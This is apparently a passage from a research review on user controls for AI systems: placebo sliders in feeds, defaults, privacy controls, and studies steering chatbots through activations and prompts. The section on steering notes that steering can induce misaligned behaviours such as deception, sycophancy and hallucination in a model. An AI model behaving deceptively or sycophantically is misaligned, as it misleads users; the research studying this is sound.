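| Working popularity slider | By date | 254 | 80 |
| Placebo popularity slider | By date | 226 | 64 |
| Button that swaps the first two threads | By date | 150 | 43 |

Each person chose some topics, such as sports or news, and browsed a feed of tweets about them for 60 seconds. The working slider had seven positions, each showing posts at a different level of popularity. The placebo slider divided the posts into seven random groups and showed one group at each position. Neither slider affected the feed until someone used it, so people who ignored a slider saw the same kind of feed as people who didn't have one.

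Afterwards, participants rated their enjoyment of the feed, satisfaction with it and feeling of control. Average satisfaction hardly differed between the five groups. Hsu and colleagues estimated the largest difference at 0.13 points on a 7-point scale, with a 96% probability that it was below 0.45.

Even 0.13 probably overstates the placebo effect. It is the gap between the working slider and the shuffled feed without a setting, the largest between any two groups. The placebo effect is the gap between the placebo slider and an ordinary feed, which was no larger than 0.13. The same comparison had given about 1 point in 2018.

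The average gain is small partly because only about 30% of the people who had a slider used it. If the whole 0.13-point gain went to those who used the working slider, they gained about 0.4 points each (0.13 ÷ 0.31), still less than half of the original effect.

### Four possible explanations

Hsu and colleagues considered four ways a placebo slider might make people more satisfied, and designed the groups to tell them apart. For each way, they estimated the probability that the effect was more than negligible, meaning it raised the odds of a high rating by over 10%.

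The random slider in the 2018 study seems to have been a real placebo. Shuffling could have improved the feed by bringing up more varied or surprising posts, but people who got a shuffled feed without a setting were no more satisfied than those whose posts appeared by date. The researchers estimated an 11% probability that randomness had a benefit.

Clicking might also be satisfying in itself if people have learned, from years of using screens, to associate it with getting what they want. The swap button was a test of this because pressing it barely improves a feed. People who pressed it were no more satisfied, and the probability of a benefit was about 25%. This estimate is less certain than the others because only 43 people used the button.

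People might also value having the option of control, even if they never use it. Hsu and colleagues call this "sovereignty". But the 336 people who had a slider and didn't use it felt no more in control than people without one. The probability that having a slider raised their feeling of control was only 9%.

The remaining explanation is that people expected the slider to work. Someone who expects a slider to improve her feed is more likely to use it, and may then pay more attention to posts that seem to show it has worked. If so, people who use a slider should feel more in control and therefore more satisfied, and the data fitted that pattern. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. The probability that using a slider had a more than negligible effect on feelings of control was 92% for the placebo and 85% for the working slider. People who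 felt more in control were also much more likely to be satisfied.

These estimates are too uncertain to show that the placebo was better than the working slider. But they give no sign that people felt more in control with the working slider, which matters most to anyone relying on users to notice when a slider is faulty.

The evidence for expectations is still indirect. Hsu and colleagues didn't ask people what they expected, because asking can change the expectation. They also couldn't decide who used a slider. They adjusted for several differences, such as how much people believed they controlled events in their own lives, but slider users may have differed in other ways too.

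### Why the first effect was larger

All 762 people saw posts that the researchers had collected by topic, which might explain why a slider made so little difference. A server also crashed six days into the study, so about 90% of participants saw posts from a pool that had stopped updating.

Hsu and colleagues therefore ran two follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users, who browsed their own feeds. In one, each person tried no setting, the working slider and the placebo. The other included a slider labeled only "Popularity". Both the three-way comparison and the minimal label came from the 2018 study. Together with the main survey participants who had used their own feeds, the experiments covered 123 people and 177 browsing sessions.

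This time, people with a slider used it in more than 60% of sessions, about twice the rate in the main experiment. Yet average satisfaction was about the same with the working slider as with no setting, and the upper estimate of the benefit was 0.43 points on a 7-point scale. Low use therefore can't fully explain why the effect was so much smaller than in 2018.

The follow-ups also made the sovereignty result less clear. People who had a slider but didn't use it felt more in control than those without one, but were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suggest that people may have understood the question about control in two ways. Those who left the slider alone may have meant that they could have changed the feed, while those who used it may have meant that they had. Perhaps only the second feeling leads to satisfaction. Survey answers about feeling in control could therefore reflect either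 one.

The researchers' remaining explanation is that the first slider was useful even when it worked at random. The 2018 feed showed only ten posts at a time, and users had to move the slider to see others. In the newer experiments, people could see more posts by scrolling.

Suppose a slider has seven positions, and each shows ten different posts chosen at random. Someone who tries them all sees 70 posts and can settle on the position whose posts she likes best. She has improved her feed, but the slider still doesn't do what its label describes.

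The retest can't show that placebo effects from controls are always small. People browsed for only a minute, probably with no particular aim, and the slider changed the feed immediately. A button such as "See less like this" takes effect later, so people have more time to imagine that it is working or decide that it isn't. Hsu and colleagues also tested only one kind of slider. A person who wants to learn which news stories are popular might depend on a slider much more, and a placebo could then mislead her about the news as well as change her satisfaction.

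### What an offer or a default can change

Merely offering people a control can have other effects. In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content* (2026), Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues showed participants identical posts from a fictional platform and offered half the participants a filter. Those offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform. But those who chose it rated the posts as more hostile than did similar people who weren't offered it.

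In a follow-up experiment, people who saw only positive posts rated the content as more hostile than people who saw a mix of positive and negative posts. Alqabandi and colleagues think the offer of a filter raises expectations, so people examine the posts more critically. Some people may also have given harsh ratings to teach the algorithm what they wanted.

In this case, expectations made people judge the content more harshly, whereas Hsu and colleagues found a small effect in the other direction. The label may explain the difference, because almost any post could pass as fairly popular, but one rude post shows that a toxicity filter has failed. The two teams also asked different questions. People can approve of a platform for offering a filter and still dislike what they see there, so a study that measured only opinions of the platform would have made the offer look entirely beneficial.

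In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) found a similar mismatch with TikTok's feed. Replacing autoplay with a play button made people feel significantly more in control of their actions. Splitting the feed into pages had a weaker measured effect, but participants liked it best.

The designer also chooses a control's starting setting. *How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* (Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects users' choices, with 3,500 UK adults who signed up to a simulated social network. The researchers worked for Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company. Participants chose between "All content types", which put 12 sensitive posts in a feed of 24, and "Reduced sensitive content", which put in two.

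When neither option was pre-selected, 24% of people chose to see less sensitive content. Pre-selecting "All content types" reduced this to 15%, and putting examples of sensitive content on the page raised it to 29%. Only five people who saw the basic page clicked "Learn more" to find those examples.

After browsing, everyone could keep or change their setting with one click. In the group with no pre-selected option, 87% kept their first choice. The researchers found no significant difference among people given a default, although more of them should have switched if the default had pushed them into a setting they disliked. Many people may not have cared much which setting they had. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Are content controls the answer to helping people curate their online feeds* suggests that people may prefer to skip a post or block an account when they see something they dislike.

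Some people did care once they had seen the feed. Those who switched to less sensitive content most often did so because something had upset them. An operator should therefore be careful about treating an untouched setting as a user's preference. If the airline starts its detail slider at "brief", many passengers will probably leave it there, including some who would have chosen longer answers.

A feeling of control can also make people take more risks. *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2010) used three online surveys of students at a North American university to test whether control over the publication of personal information would make people disclose more, even if the actual risk stayed the same or rose. The surveys varied how much of this control the students had, but not how much control they had over who could then see or use the information.

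Brandimarte and colleagues (2013) argue that people who feel more in control may disclose so much more that they end up more vulnerable. Their university, Carnegie Mellon (2012), reported that users with more privacy controls shared more sensitive information with larger and possibly riskier audiences. This can happen even when the controls work exactly as labeled, because people may overestimate how much the controls protect them.

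The danger is greater if a control does less than its label suggests. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a Facebook setting that appeared to limit data to "Friends Only", although the company still shared the data with outside apps those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. Similarly, a passenger who has deleted "travels for business" from her chatbot profile may speak more freely about her work because she assumes the assistant no longer keeps track of it.

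### When satisfaction counts as evidence

Mozilla's inactive button shows that researchers can test a sham control outside a laboratory. But for the test to be fair, the sham must provide every benefit of the real control except actual control, and the ten-post feed shows that this is easy to get wrong.

This is especially difficult with language models, because a chatbot can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose a writer moves a "Warmth" slider seven times and gets a new draft each time. Even if the slider is disconnected, she can keep the best of seven drafts. A fair sham slider would also have to produce a new draft after every movement. Another group could have a plain "Try again" button, to show how much of the benefit comes from having more drafts to choose from.

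Klusowski and colleagues also checked whether their questions could detect a real benefit from choosing. When six chocolates had no labels, people who imagined choosing one expected to enjoy it only 0.18 points more, on a 9-point scale, than people who imagined receiving one at random. When labels showed the flavours, the difference was 1.80 points. The small difference without labels is more convincing because the same questions detected the benefit of a useful choice.

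A study of sliders could go further and separate having a control from getting suitable results.

| | Results follow the person's preference | Results ignore the person's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Person has a slider | Working slider | Placebo slider |
| Person has no slider | Silent adjustment | Ordinary system |

For the silent adjustment, researchers could ask people what they prefer a week earlier and then apply those preferences without telling them. If these people are as satisfied as those with the working slider, the benefit comes from the results, and a system that learned their preferences might do just as well. If they are no more satisfied than people using the ordinary system, but both slider groups are more satisfied, the benefit comes from feeling in control.

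Participants should also say whether they think their slider works. If people with the placebo slider are as confident as people with the real one, a user's confidence is not evidence that a control works. Later trials of displays that show a model's internals should include the same check, since a display can raise trust without giving people any control.

Small effects require large studies. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

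people per group ≈ 16 × (spread of ratings ÷ difference to detect)²

where the spread is the standard deviation. If it is 1.5 points, 36 people per group are enough to detect a 1-point difference reliably, but detecting a difference of 0.13 takes about 2,130. The count must include people who never touch the slider, because those who choose to use it may have been easier to please from the start.

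Even a large study with a good sham would measure only whether a working control makes people more satisfied. People can have control and still be dissatisfied, because they don't always enjoy what they ask for. Someone who sets her feed to show fewer celebrity videos may find it duller, even though the slider worked exactly as she wanted.

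## What happened when people steered language models directly

The placebo experiments used social media feeds, but a few researchers have let people steer a chatbot. Chen and colleagues gave 19 people a dashboard where they could see and change some of what the chatbot had inferred about them.

### A dashboard of the chatbot's assumptions

The dashboard sat beside an ordinary chat window and listed the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. All four started as "unknown". As the person typed, the dashboard showed the most likely category for each and the model's confidence as a percentage. Users could pin a category at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrote its answer to match.

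The readings came from the probes described earlier, which were less accurate with these participants than on synthetic conversations. They were also less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%), averaged over all turns, including the early ones when the model had little information.

Each participant asked for help with an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used a plain chatbot for one task, a chatbot with the display for another, and a chatbot with both the display and the controls for the third.

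Many participants used the controls to find out what the chatbot would tell someone else, and nearly half noticed answers they considered biased. When one man asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and then set his socioeconomic status to "low", the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Three people got longer and more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. A woman who got better answers that way was sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile".

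A chatbot can answer the same question differently by chance, so one shortened trip is weak evidence of bias. But the control probes had worked reliably in the researchers' own tests, so participants were probably seeing real effects much of the time.

Some of the dashboard's most useful readings were wrong about the user but accurately showed how the chatbot had classified that person. The chatbot kept suggesting dresses to the man planning the Maldives trip, and the dashboard showed that it had classified him as a woman, which explained the suggestions. The researchers saw several cases like this.

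Participants were significantly more willing to use the full dashboard again than the plain chatbot. On 7-point scales, they rated their wish to see the model's inferences about them at 6.11 and their wish to use the controls at 6.00. But five found it uncomfortable to see those inferences, and seven worried about privacy. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the readings were accurate, and some trusted it less after noticing that it had used a stereotype.

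These ratings don't show whether people valued the controls or just the display, because participants filled in the questionnaire only after using the plain chatbot and the full version. Sixteen of the 19 participants were students or researchers, and most came from science or technology, so they may have enjoyed experimenting more than most people would.

Five participants said they preferred the controls to writing prompts about themselves. That is a good reason to offer a button, but the button needn't act on activations. The study did not test whether typing "I'm a man" would have removed the man's dresses just as well.

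### A slider, a calibration step and automatic learning

*Steerable Chatbots* did compare steering with typing. Fourteen people used four chatbots, all running the open model gemma-2-9b-it, for four tasks. Each task involved one preference that the software could steer:

- a present for a friend who likes jewellery (budget or luxury)
- a holiday in Paris (touristy or hipster)
- a restaurant for a date in San Francisco (Asian or American)
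- recipes to prepare in advance (for children or adults)

Participants rated their own preferences before they started. They then used a different chatbot for each task, for about five minutes.

People could type whatever they liked in all four chatbots. The plain one had only a text box. Another added a slider from −100 to 100 that set the steering strength. A third began with a calibration step, in which people chose between two answers written at different strengths. The software moved the strengths closer together after each choice, and one participant compared the process to an eye test. The last learned from conversation, so a complaint about prices would move the strength towards "budget".

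The researchers scored each reply by how close its meaning was to Yelp reviews from each end of the scale, such as reviews of cheap and expensive places. They then calculated two correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

| Chatbot | Replies and the person's stated preference | Replies and the steering strength |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.03 | – |
| Slider | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Calibration | 0.59 | 0.04 |
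| Automatic learning | 0.14 | 0.40 |

With the slider, stated preferences accounted for about 21% of the variation in the replies (0.46² ≈ 0.21), compared with almost none for the plain chatbot. The replies also followed the slider's setting, so steering could reasonably explain why they matched preferences better.

Replies under calibration matched people's preferences best of all, but they had almost no relationship to the steering strength, so it is hard to see how steering produced the match. What people typed may partly explain it. For example, one man's calibration put him at −75, well towards "budget", and he then asked for diamond studs and designer brands.

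The comparison with the plain chatbot was also uneven. Everyone used it first, to get used to the task, so they had more practice by the time they used the others. Each conversation opened with a question the researchers had written that mentioned no preference, so only a calibrated chatbot could reflect the person's taste in its first reply. That is an advantage for people who would rather not explain their preferences every time, but it is weak evidence about how well prompting works once they have explained them. The researchers also counted every reply separately, which makes the sample of 14 people look larger than it was.

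Despite the better match, participants rated the slider about the same as the plain chatbot for satisfaction, feeling of control and likelihood of using it again. The calibrated version scored higher on satisfaction and on whether people expected it to remember their preferences.

The researchers suspected that the averages hid differences in taste, since six people liked the slider best, five the automatic learning and three the calibration. When they compared each person's favourite with the plain chatbot, the favourite scored higher on every question. But this comparison favours steering because it sets the best of three chatbots against only one. Even if people had rated all four at random, the highest-rated steered chatbot would have beaten the plain one three times out of four, ignoring ties.

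People also felt more in control with their favourite chatbot, whether or not they had more control. Five people liked automatic learning best, but its final setting matched the direction of the person's stated preference only 57% of the time, not much better than chance. The slider matched 86% of the time, which is lower than one might expect given that participants set it themselves. Some had changed their minds during the task, and a person's idea of "hipster" may differ from the model's.

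Some of the disagreement was about effort. One participant liked the slider because it saved her from typing the same request repeatedly. Another preferred to "dump my thoughts" and let the model sort them out.

### Sliders found in the model's own drafts

The designers of those chatbots chose in advance which preferences people could steer. Mallavarapu and Gu's writing tool, DimSteer, looks for suitable sliders each time someone enters a prompt.

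1. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, answers the prompt 30 times. It picks words partly at random, so the drafts differ.
2. The software averages the activations at one layer over each draft, which gives one list of numbers per draft.
3. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the direction along which the 30 lists differ most. It then finds the direction that accounts for most of the remaining difference, and so on, up to three.
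4. A second language model reads drafts from the two ends of each direction, names the quality that separates them, and decides which end has more of it.
5. The software removes a slider if its name nearly repeats another's, and shows the rest with sample text for each end.

The method produced "Urgency", "Formality" and "Directness" for an urgent message asking colleagues to help fix a crash. For a description of a night market, it produced "Vivid", "Sensational" and "Atmosphere", which are harder to tell apart.

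Sixteen people revised drafts for the same five prompts with the sliders and with a chat box that used the same model. Half started with the sliders and half with the chat box.

| Measure | Chat box | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Median mental demand, out of 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Median effort, out of 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Median frustration, out of 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Average time per task | 5.72 minutes | 3.22 minutes |
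| Median revisions per task | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Median perceived success, out of 7 | 6 | 6 |

People finished faster with the sliders even though they made more revisions, so the average revision must have taken less time. They felt about equally successful with both tools, but no independent readers compared the finished texts. The sliders may have helped people produce equally good drafts with less work, or people may have settled for a draft sooner because they had only a few sliders to try.

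Fourteen of the 16 participants said the sliders took less effort than the chat box, but only nine felt more in control of the text with the sliders, while seven felt more in control with the chat box. Eight would use the sliders for their own writing, and eight would use the chat box. The full version of DimSteer also accepts written instructions, but the researchers had asked people to rely on the sliders during those tasks. Several wanted both sliders and written instructions, and one who preferred the chat box wrote, "I have the freedom to explain what exactly I want."

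The sliders seem to have been most useful for suggesting changes. All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, and 15 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for those changes in a prompt. For a description of a storm, the tool offered a slider called "Dissonance". A participant who wanted the scene to feel more uncomfortable liked the slider and said she couldn't have described that quality. This supports the claim that people have preferences they can't easily put into words, and it is better evidence than the budget example because a stored note can't help someone who doesn't know what to write in it.

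Mallavarapu and Gu had earlier tested the method on 245 style requests from eight people, and its top two directions covered only about 44% of the kinds of change requested. In the later study, five of the 16 participants made a slider of their own by typing a name for it.

People were unsure whether the sliders changed only what their labels described. The median answer was 4.5 out of 7, too close to the neutral 4 to count as agreement. Thirteen of the 16 were careful enough to use a view that highlighted the differences between drafts. This view works for a short message, where the writer can check every changed word. It would work less well for a chatbot's advice, because someone asking for advice usually can't tell whether a changed sentence is still true.

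### A display without a slider

A display might help people even if they can change the model only through words. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to design an emotional-support chatbot by writing its system prompt. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. Before chatting with it, 42 participants saw a circular chart of the personality their prompt was likely to produce, and the other 38 did not.

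The chart covered eight pairs of opposite traits, such as empathetic versus unempathetic and sycophantic versus honest. For each pair, the researchers made a vector by subtraction, much as they would for steering, but used it only for measurement. They took the model's activation at the end of the system prompt and calculated how far it extended along the vector.

Everyone had first guessed how strongly their chatbot would show each trait. The guesses differed significantly from the activation scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. People expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores showed.

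"Misjudged" may be too strong, because the researchers compared the guesses with activation scores, not with what the chatbots said. The scales also differed, since participants guessed from 0 to 10, while each score was a fraction of the highest value the researchers had obtained with specially written prompts. Someone who guessed 7 when the score was 0.3 may have been wrong about the chatbot, or may only have meant something different by 7. Higher guesses for a trait did tend to go with higher scores for it, and the correlation for empathy was 0.68.

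The chart was also less reliable for hallucination and sycophancy, two of the traits that matter most to safety. When the researchers tested the scores on prompts written to show a trait at five different levels, the intended level accounted for 73 to 90% of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy and formality. It accounted for only 34% for hallucination and a little over half for sycophancy.

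People rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05. But they revised their prompts no more than the other participants did (an average of 1.64 prompts each, compared with 1.58). They also ended up with similar model personalities and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

People who had the chart trusted their chatbots more at the end than people who didn't, with average ratings of 5.60 and 5.13 on a 7-point scale. This is weaker evidence that the chart raised trust than it seems, because the group with the chart started out slightly more trusting, and its trust did not rise significantly more than the other group's. If the chart did raise trust, that would be worrying, because nothing suggests that people became better at telling when to rely on the chatbot.

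In at least one case the chart was a useful warning. A participant had asked for truth and honesty in the prompt, and the chart indicated that the chatbot wouldn't give them much weight. The chatbot then said something false. The participant might have turned honesty up if there had been a slider, but without one they could only reword a request that was already explicit.

### What people think a control does

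*From Attribution to Action* (2026) describes people who used activation steering to correct two kinds of fault in a model. All of them succeeded, but only one understood what the control did. The control scaled existing activations, so a setting of −1 removed them and +1 doubled them. Most of the others thought it adjusted the model's weights, and one thought it fine-tuned the model.

The participants evidently didn't need the right explanation to fix the faults, but a wrong one could mislead people later. Someone who thinks a slider retrains the model might expect the change to last after she resets the slider, or to affect other people's conversations. The participants raised the risks of steering too hard and of causing changes elsewhere, and worried that checking a few individual cases was not enough.

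Better interfaces can make internals easier to explore. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) let non-experts run a standard research experiment in a web browser. The experiment copies activations from one prompt into another to find out which layers matter for an answer, such as that the Colosseum is in Rome. Of the 32 people who used the tool, 21 wrote their own prompts to test, compared with 1 of 29 in the comparison group. The tool's users also found the work less mentally demanding. But PatchLens is for learning how a model works, and people who enjoy such experiments may not want to run them whenever they need an answer.

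*Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs* describes an interface for everyday use that steers the open model Llama 3.1 8B through sparse autoencoder features. The researchers thought that existing tools overwhelmed people with too many features to choose from. They simplified the controls and showed responses for comparison, so that people could learn what steering did. In their tests, the most valuable use for people without technical training was creating a persona for a particular purpose, which people already do with written prompts.

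### Sliders that work through text

A slider can adjust a model's behavior through the prompt, without direct access to its activations. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people eight personality sliders for a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's standard developer API. Each slider had five positions, and the software added a written definition of the chosen position to the prompt with every message. Participants talked to the chatbot about a stressful week, a nightmare and a difficult team project, and could move one slider after each reply.

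Participants valued being able to adjust the chatbot, and many described it as a friend or partner. Their trust in it averaged 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.57 before the study, but the earlier figure measured trust in automated systems in general. Everyone had the sliders, so the increase could have come from GPT-4.1 being pleasant to talk to. The study shows that people can enjoy personality sliders that don't change the model's internals.

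Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, tested a method that lies between prompting and steering. In their tool, a writer can select a word in her own prompt, such as "funny", and turn it into a slider. At each step, the software calculates how likely every possible next word is with "funny" in the prompt and without it. The slider then multiplies the difference:

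log *p*(slider) = log *p*(without) + λ × [log *p*(with) − log *p*(without)]

If the word "glitter" has a 2% probability of coming next without "funny" in the prompt and 4% with it, then its probability is 2% at λ = 0 and 4% at λ = 1, which matches an ordinary prompt. Each further increase of 1 in λ doubles it, to 8% at λ = 2 and 16% at λ = 3, before the software rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. The method needs access to the model's next-word probabilities, which a chat window doesn't provide, but it doesn't change the activations.

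Twelve people used this tool and a chat box, both running Qwen3-8B, to reproduce emails and explanations that the researchers had written. Each target text had four required qualities, such as a formal tone or a particular audience. Raters who didn't know which tool had produced a text found an average of 3.61 of the four qualities with the sliders and 3.31 with the chat box. The gain is small, but it is more convincing because it was measured against a fixed target instead of relying on writers' own judgments of success.

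The gain in perceived control was much larger, from 4.08 to 6.25 out of 7. DimSteer's participants had been almost evenly divided on control, perhaps because they had to set aside their own words. Here, the sliders were inside sentences that people had written. The tool also suggested preferences, highlighted the words each slider had affected and kept a map of earlier drafts, so the gain can't be attributed to the sliders alone. Eight of the 12 participants still preferred plain prompting for simple tasks.

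Sliders are good for setting the size of a change, which is hard to do in a chat box. One participant wanted a text cut by half, but the model cut it to a fifth of its length, and he could only add words like "slightly" and try again. But another participant had to push a slider to its maximum first to learn what the positions in between meant.

### Whether the gains come from the internals

The user studies differ in their models and in what their controls changed, but most compared a new tool with an ordinary chatbot.

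| Study | Model | People | What the control changes | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMa2Chat-13B | 19 | Activations | Plain chatbot |
| *Steerable Chatbots* | gemma-2-9b-it | 14 | Activations | Plain chatbot |
| Mallavarapu and Gu | Qwen3.5-4B | 16 | Activations | Chat box |
| Karny and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 80 | Nothing (display only) | No display |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 12 | Next-word probabilities or prompt text | Chat box |
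| Jayasiriwardene and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 60 | Prompt text | No comparison group |

None of these studies compared activation steering with a hidden prompt using the same slider. When the sliders beat the chat box, it could be because steering activations works better than prompting, or because dragging is easier than typing. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) came closer to testing the slider itself, by comparing a chat interface with a five-level slider for answer complexity to a similar one without it. But that comparison doesn't show whether the slider should steer activations or change a hidden prompt.

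Tests without users show that a slider's effect can depend heavily on the method behind it. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with the simplest alternative, a line in the prompt such as "formality: 2/7". They tried each at seven levels, and another language model rated the results from 1 to 7. Each extra level raised the rating by an average of 0.61 points with their method and 0.32 with the prompt line, compared with 1 point for a perfect slider. A slider that only inserts a number into the prompt may therefore feel weak, although Jayasiriwardene and colleagues' fuller definitions might do better.

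Activation steering works better for some emotions than for others. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) collected over 7,000 ratings of steered text from 190 people, who read the text but did not control the steering. Moderate steering made text noticeably more fearful or disgusted and left it easy to understand, but it had very little effect on surprise, so a slider for surprise would have done almost nothing.

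Prompting did better than steering in the most direct comparison of the two methods. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested them on personality, sentiment and language features, with targets at three levels of detail. Steering sometimes matched or beat prompting for the broadest targets. As the targets became more specific, prompting worked about as well as before, while steering fell well behind. This doesn't settle which would work better for a slider, because people use a slider to move by small degrees along one broad trait, and steering did best on broad traits.

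A fair trial with users would give two groups the same model, the same tasks and identical sliders. Moving the "Warmth" slider would add a steering vector for one group and change a hidden sentence in the prompt for the other. Any difference between the groups would come from access to activations. A third group, with a slider that did nothing, would show how much either method added beyond the pleasure of having a control. Personality sliders would be a good place to start because both kinds already exist. *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time* describes a set that works by steering and evaluates it with a language model as judge and a standard personality questionnaire.

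The researchers would have to match the sliders so that each position changed the warmth of a text by the same amount in both groups. Otherwise, they would be comparing a strong slider with a weak one. They should also match the waiting time, since DimSteer took about 15 seconds to write each steered draft. The trial should include long conversations, because most of these studies gave people only a few minutes per task, and the benefit of a slider that holds a preference steady would appear over hours or weeks.

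DimSteer would need a further comparison, because it uses activations both to find its sliders and to apply them. Mallavarapu and Gu began this comparison by showing eight other people two sets of slider names for each of four prompts, one from DimSteer and one suggested by a commercial chatbot. People preferred DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 choices. They judged individual names from DimSteer and the chatbot useful about equally often (81% and 84%), but DimSteer's were more often both useful and unexpected (29% and 17%). Nobody moved a slider in this test, so it shows only that activations may be a good source of ideas for sliders. A tool could find "Dissonance" in the activations and still apply it by adding a sentence to the prompt.

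The airline, which rents a model and can send it only text, could already build sliders like those of Jayasiriwardene and colleagues. It would need the developer to give it access to the model's activations only if steering worked better than a well-written hidden prompt, which no user study has yet shown.

The case for access is stronger for a display like Chen and colleagues'. The airline could ask a second model to guess each passenger's income from her messages, but that guess would not reveal what the airline's own model had inferred about her. The man who kept getting dresses already knew his own gender but needed to know which gender the chatbot had assigned him.

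## Unintended effects of steering on accuracy and safety

DimSteer's users weren't sure that its sliders changed only what their labels described. A steering slider might change more for two reasons. First, a strong push can cause general damage by taking the activations far from anything in the model's training. Second, a model represents far more traits than there are numbers in an activation, so the traits' directions can't all be at right angles, and a push along one is partly a push along others.

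Reversing the slider helps distinguish general damage, which should appear in both directions, from effects of overlap, which should change sign. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that weak steering sometimes improved a model's scores on tests unrelated to the trait. When they steered the other way, the gains disappeared or became losses. Some side effects therefore seem to come from overlap, and a few are beneficial.

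### Which behaviours respond

Some behaviours respond to steering much better than others. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tried to produce 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, by steering it and by telling it what to be. GPT-4.1 rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed each behaviour.

| Kind of behaviour | Example | Steering | Prompting |
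|---|---|---|---|
| Personality trait | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock character | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figure | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Their explanation is that steering can adjust a model's general disposition, such as how outgoing it is, but can't supply facts, such as what Marie Curie discovered. This is fairly encouraging for sliders, since people mostly want them for tone and manner. But the misaligned behaviours included sycophancy and hallucination, so steering can also introduce faults.

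As Bas and Novak raised the steering strength, the trait usually became stronger, peaked at a low or moderate setting and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Averaged over all trials, steered answers scored 44.0 out of 100 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models that were only prompted. Coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages apparently include strengths that no designer would allow, so a well-chosen limit would help. But relevance was already falling before the trait peaked, so a user who wants the full effect will probably get less relevant answers.

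Developers need to test each slider, because they can't tell from the examples behind its vector whether it will work. Bas and Novak measured how sharply each behaviour's positive and negative examples differed, and found almost no correlation between that difference and steering success (−0.045).

That test's result may not carry over to other tasks. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made vectors for 36 writing preferences that an app might offer. On two small models, formal tone, informal tone and bullet points were among the most reliable, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the least. Emojis worked well on one model but not on the other.

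They had tuned each vector on short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. When they used the same settings for summaries and emails, many traits became much weaker, while the tweet style became stronger. The airline might tune a "Formal" slider on questions about luggage and find that it has a rather different effect when a passenger asks for help with a letter of complaint.

### Steering compared with prompting

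*AxBench*, a set of tests covering 500 concepts, made the standard comparison of steering and prompting. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for showing the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any part is rated zero, the whole score is zero, so a row of emojis that ignores the question gets a zero.

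In *AxBench* (2025), prompting beat almost every steering method. One method, which learned its steering direction through training, was competitive with prompting on the smaller of two models but much worse on the larger one.

Newer methods have narrowed the gap between steering and other ways of controlling models. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose sparse autoencoder features that matched the tags people had put on their forum posts, and set the strength of each feature separately. Steering then did nearly as well as a common form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. They think prompting is hard to match because developers train models to follow instructions, and they describe steering with features as "controlled damage".

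Another approach, used in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), is to copy what a prompt does to the activations, varying the strength from one piece of text to the next. It compared well with prompting on AxBench, but prompting remained better for complex instructions. The method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lost to prompting on AxBench but beat it on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tried. People would be more likely to use a slider for personality and emotion than for most of AxBench's concepts.

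AxBench measures only two kinds of damage, though. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, and also tested knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusals. On both of their models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than their main prompting method also did more damage overall.

The results for the smaller model include tests in English and four other languages. Each figure is a change on a scale from 0 to 2.

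| | Prompt | Vector made by subtraction | Method that imitates prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in the concept, English | 0.96 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Loss of relevance, English | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Loss of relevance, other languages | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Loss of fluency, English | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Loss of fluency, other languages | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.05 |

Subtraction, the simplest way to make a slider, had about a third of the prompt's effect and reduced relevance more than twice as much. This loss more than doubled when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, so an airline that tested its sliders only in English would underestimate it for many passengers.

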